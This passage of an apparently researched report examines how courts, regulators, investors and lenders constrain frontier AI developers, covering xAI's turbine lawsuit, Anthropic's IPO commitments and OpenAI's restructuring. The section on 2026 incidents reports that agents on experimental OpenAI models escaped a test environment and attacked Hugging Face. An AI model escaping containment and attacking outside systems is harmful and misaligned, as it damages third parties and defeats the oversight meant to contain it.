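The penalty is small compared with what the electricity is worth to xAI. One violation a day for a year would cost at most about 45 million dollars, while a data center using 495 megawatts earns almost 5 billion dollars a year by Cleanview's lower estimate. Even if a court found ten violations a day, the penalty would be less than a tenth of that amount. The NAACP's main leverage is therefore the possibility of a shutdown order.

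### The federal government's objection

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off Grok's power. In an attached statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described Grok as one of only four proprietary state-of-the-art models that can support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on secret networks. Stanley said that Grok, used through the military's Maven targeting system, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, in Iran. Stanley also said that many military tools would suffer if limits on energy or computing kept the Pentagon from using and upgrading its version of the model.

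This argument is serious, but it may not apply to the whole site. Running an existing model for the military presumably takes a small part of Colossus 2's power. Training its successors takes far more, so the Pentagon's interest in upgrades is a better reason to protect the rest of that power than its use of the current model.

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also wrote to the court, warning that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy and upset the division of labor between federal and state regulators. The state agency maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. According to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026), in July the EPA's administrator joined the effort to dismiss the case, despite what the agency had written about portable turbines in January.

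The department's legal argument, which did not depend on national security, was that its right to join a citizen suit includes a right to end one, and that a judge may not review its reasons. It also argued that because the penalties go to the Treasury, the NAACP was trying to collect fines for a government that did not want them, and that the Constitution leaves the decision to seek them to the president. The act lets the government block a citizen suit by prosecuting the polluter itself, but the department objected that this would force it to bring a case it opposes.

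### Judge Brown's rulings

Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's argument on October 19. She let the government join the case but found no plausible reading of the act that would let it end a citizen suit on its own. Mississippi Today quotes her as writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act. She considered the national security concerns irrelevant to that question, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

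On October 30, Judge Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She rejected its arguments that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. On the constitutional question, she wrote that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the president's power, The Vanguard USA reported. She has not yet found xAI liable, but she has rejected the claim that the turbines were mobile, which xAI relied on when it built the plant. The ruling means that a developer cannot safely rely on a state agency's letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had described that risk over the summer in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

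The government has kept trying to end the NAACP's suit. Within days of the first ruling, it filed a claim against the NAACP asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). On November 30, it asked for permission to appeal, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

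An appeal could succeed. It would go to the Fifth Circuit, whose judges split almost evenly over citizen suits in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil. Eight of them signed an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven saw no constitutional problem in that case, partly because the federal government supported the suit, but it does not support the suit over xAI's turbines.

### The undecided injunction

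On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. To get one, it must show that it is likely to win, that its members will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to xAI, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

The court scheduled a hearing for August 24 and then postponed it, according to Webull. As of early December 2026, seven months after the request, Brown had not ruled. Her October 30 decision helps the NAACP on the first requirement because it rejects xAI's main defense. The Pentagon's statement is likely to matter more for this ruling than it did in October, because the judge now has to weigh the public interest.

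### What the pressure changed

No court has yet ordered xAI to switch off a turbine, and there is no public sign that the dispute interrupted any Grok training. The plant's capacity more than tripled while the NAACP prepared and pursued its case.

In late July 2026, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, starting as early as August 2026 and finishing by July 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Those dates follow the state's existing 12-month limit almost exactly, since the first turbines arrived in August 2025 and the last apparently in July 2026. The agreement may therefore have added little to what the state already required. The agency has since relaxed that limit, letting some turbines run for five more months because the permanent ones are late.

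xAI would probably have built the permanent plant without the lawsuit too, since it applied for the permit almost six months before the NAACP gave notice. Campaigners challenged that permit, but regulators upheld it in November. Eight of the permitted turbines, converted jet engines of up to 50 megawatts each, were already on site by early that month, according to TechRadar's *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*.

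The lawsuit's clearest result so far is the October 30 ruling, which will make it harder for the next developer to claim that it can run a power plant on trailers in Mississippi without a permit. The suit may also have made xAI more eager to finish the permitted plant, though the company already had good reason to want reliable power.

### Whether building made xAI more exposed

In one respect, xAI had much more to lose after it built. If Mississippi had refused the turbines in July 2025, the company would have had to find power elsewhere and start later. By the spring of 2026, Colossus 2 was running and depended heavily on a single power plant, so a shutdown order could have left a huge number of chips idle. xAI was then like the mine owner in the obsolescing bargain, who can no longer leave. A settlement then could have been worth billions to xAI.

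Those chips also made a shutdown harder to obtain. A judge considering an injunction has to weigh the harm it would do to xAI and the public, and that harm grew with every building the company opened. The Pentagon could not have told a court in 2025 that its operations relied on the Southaven site, because the site was still empty. Mississippi could have refused at the start, but now it had an investment to defend: the $20 billion that xAI had announced it would spend in the state.

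xAI's exposure has also begun to shrink. Around the start of December 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electric utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would supply almost another gigawatt, although the utility did not confirm the figure or how much was available immediately, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Together with the eight permitted turbines, that could cover roughly the 1.2 gigawatts that the data center needs. An order to stop the temporary turbines would have threatened most of the site in June. By the end of the year it may only slow the site's expansion.

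That expansion is large, however. Skidmore reports that two more buildings will raise the campus to 1.7 gigawatts, and Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk announced two further data centers at Southaven in late October. If xAI again needs electricity before the grid or the permanent plant can supply it, the October 30 ruling will make it riskier to bring in more trailers.

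## Compute contracts and shareholders: Anthropic's public offering

xAI built the data centers it was in such a hurry to power. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rents most of its compute, so its own long-term commitments consist mainly of contracts. Outsiders could examine those contracts in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and had to file a prospectus describing its finances and risks. By early November it had promised to pay about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion.

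### Thirteen years of revenue

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. This ratio depends heavily on growth. A year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and the same commitments would have equaled about 160 years of revenue. If revenue is $68 billion in the first year and then grows by half every year, total revenue will equal the $895 billion in commitments in about five years.

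The last payments are due in 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, so next year's payments are a better test of the strain on the company than the total. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company must also pay salaries and other costs.

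Anthropic can afford its compute payments for a while. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale. Together, these sums would cover about three and a half years of payments at next year's level, but the payments will grow as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives.

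Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that business customers who pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

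### What Anthropic owes each supplier

The table combines the contract terms that Tom's Hardware collected from the October prospectus with the updated minimums that Sean reports. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About 161.2 in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
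| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's uncorrected material breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's uncorrected material breach |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for Microsoft's breach or for capacity it has not delivered |
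| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | Partly: either side can end 34.9 of it if Lambda fails to lease a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed 20 | First capacity in 2027 | Only for AMD's uncorrected material breach |

Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031. The amounts in the table don't add up to $895.4 billion because they mix minimums, maximums and estimates, and because Anthropic has other contracts that it does not describe separately.

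The Amazon contract is take-or-pay. If Anthropic has bought only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it must still pay the remaining $20 billion, under what Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls a "true-up" provision. The Google contract has a similar clause.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's commitments were already on such terms in September, when it planned to spend $518 billion with six suppliers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That 80 percent was $413.7 billion in contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. Most of the rest was the contract with SpaceXAI, which owns the Memphis data centers.

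The parties do renegotiate these contracts, but that autumn they made them larger. Between late September and early November, the minimum for Google rose by $10.2 billion, the minimum for Microsoft by $13.5 billion, and the maximum for SpaceXAI by $36 billion.

The cloud companies earn money only as they deliver capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered. A town that delays a supplier's data center may therefore free Anthropic from a bill it could not have canceled itself. Anthropic would lose the capacity, but it would also be under less pressure to earn money.

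The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest for Anthropic to leave. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so a 90-day notice period would cost a little over $9 billion. But SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, can use the same notice clause to take its chips back.

### What flexibility costs

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It also cited a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without that charge, it would still have made an operating profit.

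Anthropic has not published the difference in price between short-term and long-term compute contracts. Short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. If that compute cost 13 percent more than the same capacity under a long contract, the difference would be about $575 million, or roughly the whole operating loss.

A developer can keep the option to stop at short notice, but it pays more every month to do so. The higher price gives it a reason to sign long contracts even when it is unsure what it will train.

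### Whether the contracts force Anthropic to hurry

A compute contract fixes how much capacity Anthropic will have, when it should arrive and roughly how much revenue the company will need. It does not determine which models Anthropic trains, when it trains them or what safeguards it uses. Anthropic can therefore generally postpone a model at an outsider's request without breaking a contract with a supplier.

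Anthropic's compute commitments arguably force it to release better models quickly, because it has to pay its suppliers whatever happens and its customers can switch to a better model. Third-quarter results offer some support. Revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, compared with about 144 percent growth in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. According to the same post, Anthropic claims in the prospectus that its business will lose to competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI.

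Anthropic can move its compute between uses. It describes its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads," and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has built software to distribute work across chips from several makers. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 percent. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more compute than it had.

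Moving capacity from training to customers could bring in money quickly. In the first half, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. If it had moved $1 billion of compute from research to customers and earned only half that return, its revenue would have risen by more than $3 billion. The actual figure depends on how many customers it was turning away and what they would have paid. Using the same capacity for safety research would mean giving up that revenue, since safety research earns nothing directly, but it would not increase Anthropic's compute bill.

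Over a few weeks or months, the compute contracts put little pressure on Anthropic to train its next model, because it can postpone the model and use its chips to serve paying customers. Over a year or more, the pressure is much greater, because customers would start to leave for better models while Anthropic still had to pay for the compute. A slowdown that also covered its rivals would ease this pressure, since customers would have no better model to switch to.

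### What investors asked for before the offering

Investors have the most leverage over a company when it is short of money, and Anthropic had plenty. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held about $131.7 billion. An investor who refused to join the May round would hardly have affected what the company could do that year.

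Some of the largest investors attached conditions to their funding, but these concerned growth and chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Mint reports that Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips went into use. An investor could also make funding depend on an outside safety test, much as SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI depend on a corporate restructuring.

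### Demand for the shares and the Center for AI Safety's statement

Public investors probably affected the price. Anthropic reportedly considered a valuation of around $2 trillion in early October, then lowered its target to about $1.5 trillion before presenting the offering to investors. At the higher valuation, the same number of shares would have raised about $27 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* describes a sell-off in technology shares that month, made worse by reports of Anthropic's slowing growth, so safety was probably not the main reason for the cut.

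Demand was strong at the lower valuation. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of stock when only $81 billion was for sale. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, points out that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Even if two-thirds of the orders were padding, buyers wanted about twice as much stock as they could get.

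On the same day, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

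The statement had no visible effect on demand. The shares closed their first day of trading up 17 percent, the Associated Press reported, and the underwriting banks used their option to buy extra shares. But this is weak evidence about the effect such statements can have, because investors had already ordered several times the available stock when this one came out. The statement might have mattered more in October, when Anthropic was still deciding what valuation to seek.

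### What shareholders can vote on

A buyer in the offering received a share of Anthropic's future profits and very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent | No |
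| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects most of the board | No |
| N | Suppliers and other business partners | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' single Class F share is enough to win all three even if every other shareholder votes against their candidates. The founders also hold Class A shares, so outside investors have less than 49.9 percent of the vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote, so any leverage they have comes from their contracts.

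The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic created it to balance profit against the company's stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can replace most of the directors. thezvi is skeptical, noting that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

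Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. The company warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. Its voting structure makes it equally hard for shareholders to demand more caution or more speed.

Shareholders can still sell their shares, or sue if the prospectus was misleading. Heavy selling would lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new shares, but the company would keep the $117 billion it already has.

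### The share price on November 30

On November 30, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The same day, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next training run. Investors may have welcomed the delay, but the timing alone does not establish that.

One day's price is poor evidence for that. The shares had traded for less than two weeks and had been volatile, losing about 8 percent on their second day. Amodei announced the delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words that also called for new regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, so investors may have been reacting to another part of the essay or to unrelated news.

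The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. It added about $260 billion to Anthropic's fully diluted valuation, which counts shares the company has yet to issue. That is more than three times its annual revenue at the October rate, and a six-week delay is unlikely to be worth so much to shareholders. A better test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies in the minutes after the essay and several similar announcements.

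The rise at least counts against the claim that investors will always punish a developer for slowing down. If some sold because of the delay, buying by others more than offset those sales.

### Lenders and the Bank of England's warning

Lenders have leverage mainly before they lend the money. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that would buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts the deal at $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion instead of $20 billion.

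This guarantee gives the lenders less reason to question Anthropic's plans and gives Broadcom more. Broadcom makes these chips for Google, and resale is a concern because fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease to someone else. In the earlier model, this means they have a lower salvage value.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay its rent. The interest rate is 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A safety pause that hurt revenue enough could trigger the higher rate.

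In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque," according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing. Broadcom supplies Anthropic's equipment, guarantees part of the debt that pays for it, offers Anthropic loans to cover the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

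The Bank's warning does not stop anyone from lending, but it may make lenders more cautious. Some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on borrowed money to buy chips and build data centers. Anthropic told investors that if that money becomes scarce or expensive, its contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." Lenders could therefore slow a frontier developer without dealing with it directly. But they would do so to protect their money, and would probably first refuse the developers with the weakest revenue, which might include one that had slowed down for safety reasons.

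## Approval of a corporate change: OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

Two state attorneys general had considerable say over OpenAI in 2025, whereas Anthropic's investors got almost no say in how that company is run. The attorneys general had this leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI and the company wanted to change its legal form. They kept the charity in control and got safety commitments in writing, but they lost most of their leverage once the change was complete.

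### Why the attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up and controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. That control was a charitable asset, so the nonprofit's directors could not simply give it away. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated in October 2024 that the control was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025).

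A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who give away its assets, so attorneys general bring these suits instead. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. The extent of California's authority was open to argument. In a May 2025 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) listed it among the issues raised in a petition against the company.

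Either official could have asked a court to block the change. OpenAI therefore wanted both to declare that they would not object.

### The two plans

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI intended to restructure. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the for-profit subsidiary. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control. It still planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and remove the cap on investors' returns.

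The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the revision. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of California civic groups, claims some credit for pushing Bonta to investigate, and Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its nonprofit mission. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate, but only the attorneys general could give OpenAI the statements it needed. Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would probably have carried out something close to the December plan.

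Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and negotiated for several more months. OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025.

### SoftBank's deadline

On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not completed the restructuring by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, the December payment would fall to $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could then seek other investors to make up the difference.

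Because of the deadline, an official who took six more months to decide could put $20 billion at risk, about three times what OpenAI had raised in its October 2024 funding round. Before the deal, the same delay would mainly have set back OpenAI's schedule. An attorney general could use the deadline as leverage without winning a lawsuit, since a case that lasted into the spring could have been enough.

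Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, also had to agree to the change, so the deadline strengthened its position too. It received a 27 percent stake, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, though Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with such services.

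SoftBank's threat to cut its investment had probably weakened by the autumn, because it would have given up shares worth about two-thirds more than it was paying. It had agreed to invest at a price that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, including the new money. When the restructuring was completed, the nonprofit's stake of about 26 percent was worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. However, the higher valuation may have assumed that the restructuring would go through.

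SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, and the round reached $41 billion with money from other investors, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

California also had an interest in keeping OpenAI in the state, and an official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to ask too much of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Bonta shortly before the deal that the company would stay and grow in California, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Asianet Newsable. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025) mentions jobs and tax revenue and requires the company to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties.

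### What the states obtained

| Commitment | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | It lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special shares |
| The safety committee can halt a release | A committee of the nonprofit's board | The agreement doesn't let the states order a halt |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's board | It is hard to prove what directors considered |
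| 21 days' notice of certain changes | California | It provides time to object but no veto |
| Regular meetings with directors and executives | California | There is no fixed list of what OpenAI must disclose |

The Safety and Security Committee has the broadest power over models. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also had to sign an internal contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety-related actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

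Much of this existed before the restructuring. The California agreement traces the committee's authority to a September 2024 board resolution and describes the right of approval as "consistent with current practice." The states made sure the committee stayed in the nonprofit, and they will get advance notice if OpenAI plans to change the committee's powers.

OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense. A public offering of shares is not on the list, although OpenAI was preparing for one. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

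### What California can still enforce

Once the states approved the restructuring, they could no longer stop it by withholding approval. California can still sue if OpenAI breaks a promise in its agreement with the state, because neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes. For example, the state would have a strong case if OpenAI moved the safety committee into the company. The agreement sets no penalty for a violation, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

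California's approval also depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, and the state kept all its other legal rights. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the deal, claiming that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. Bonta has not publicly reopened the approval.

The committee's decisions are much harder to enforce. The committee can stop a release, but the agreement does not require it to stop any particular one. If it approved a dangerous model after following the proper procedure, California would have little basis for a claim under the agreement.

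### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The models were still in testing, so the safety committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee might have prevented it by using its wider authority over safety practices in "model development" to demand a more secure test environment.

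There is no public report of the committee ever halting a release. In September OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra, but attributed this to concerns from its own researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The committee may have been privately involved in that delay and in the training pauses OpenAI announced that summer and fall.

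California sued both the nonprofit and the company on November 16 under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which it could have used even if OpenAI had never been a charity. The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has cooperated with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

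The 2025 agreement entitled California to quarterly meetings with senior executives and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. The state still had to issue subpoenas after the attack, and it says OpenAI answered them with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the meetings didn't give California the information it needed.

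The deal brought one safety specialist onto the nonprofit's board. Kolter was the only director there who did not also serve on the company's board, and both states had required OpenAI to add a second. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI. California's complaint quotes the same sentence but attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

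### Whether the states settled for too little

Critics mainly doubt that the nonprofit will use its control. Weissman called that control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they would have to restrain.

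The review is less reliable on the safety committee. It says the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but the agreement contains no such duty. The agreement does require the company to supply any staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The board could therefore get the committee more help if it wanted to. The review also says OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

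In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose and ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. Jennings emphasized that the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from oversight altogether. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

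The states achieved a great deal compared with the December 2024 plan, but less compared with OpenAI's previous structure, in which the nonprofit already controlled the business and the safety committee already existed. They could probably have insisted on more directors who served only the nonprofit, which would have directly addressed the critics' main complaint. This would have been a very small concession for OpenAI compared with $20 billion of funding.

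### Musk's attempt to undo the change

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He later asked the court to unwind the 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. His lawyer argued that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" through a hasty deal.

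On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he did not understand what OpenAI was doing until 2023, but OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. It presented evidence that in 2018 he had agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract large investors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding.

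Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, reports that jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises if they decided the claim was filed too late. The case therefore shows little about whether a court would undo such a restructuring when someone sues in time. An attorney general who challenged the 2025 change would face a different timing question, because Musk's claims concerned much older events.

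Even a challenge filed on time would now require a drastic remedy. In October 2025, before SoftBank's final payment, a court could have simply put the restructuring on hold. By the time of the verdict, investors had put in the full $41 billion and OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so a judge who unwound the restructuring would have had to decide what to give the people who had bought shares in the new company.

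Musk promised to appeal and asked the court for a separate final judgment so that he could do so immediately. As of October 2026, the court had not issued one. In his remaining claims, Musk accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about those claims too, citing "fierce competition" in AI, and has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

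## Control over training data: Meta and European regulators

Training a model on someone's data is even harder to undo than OpenAI's restructuring, because a court could look up who had bought which shares, but nobody can determine what one person's post contributed to a trained model. Regulators who want to keep data out of a model therefore need to act before training starts. In 2024 Ireland's regulator acted in time with Meta, but it reached X, Elon Musk's social network, about three months after training had started.

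### Meta's pause

In March 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults across the European Union. The DPC is Meta's lead privacy regulator for the EU because Meta has its main European office in Ireland. In June, Meta announced that training would begin on June 26.

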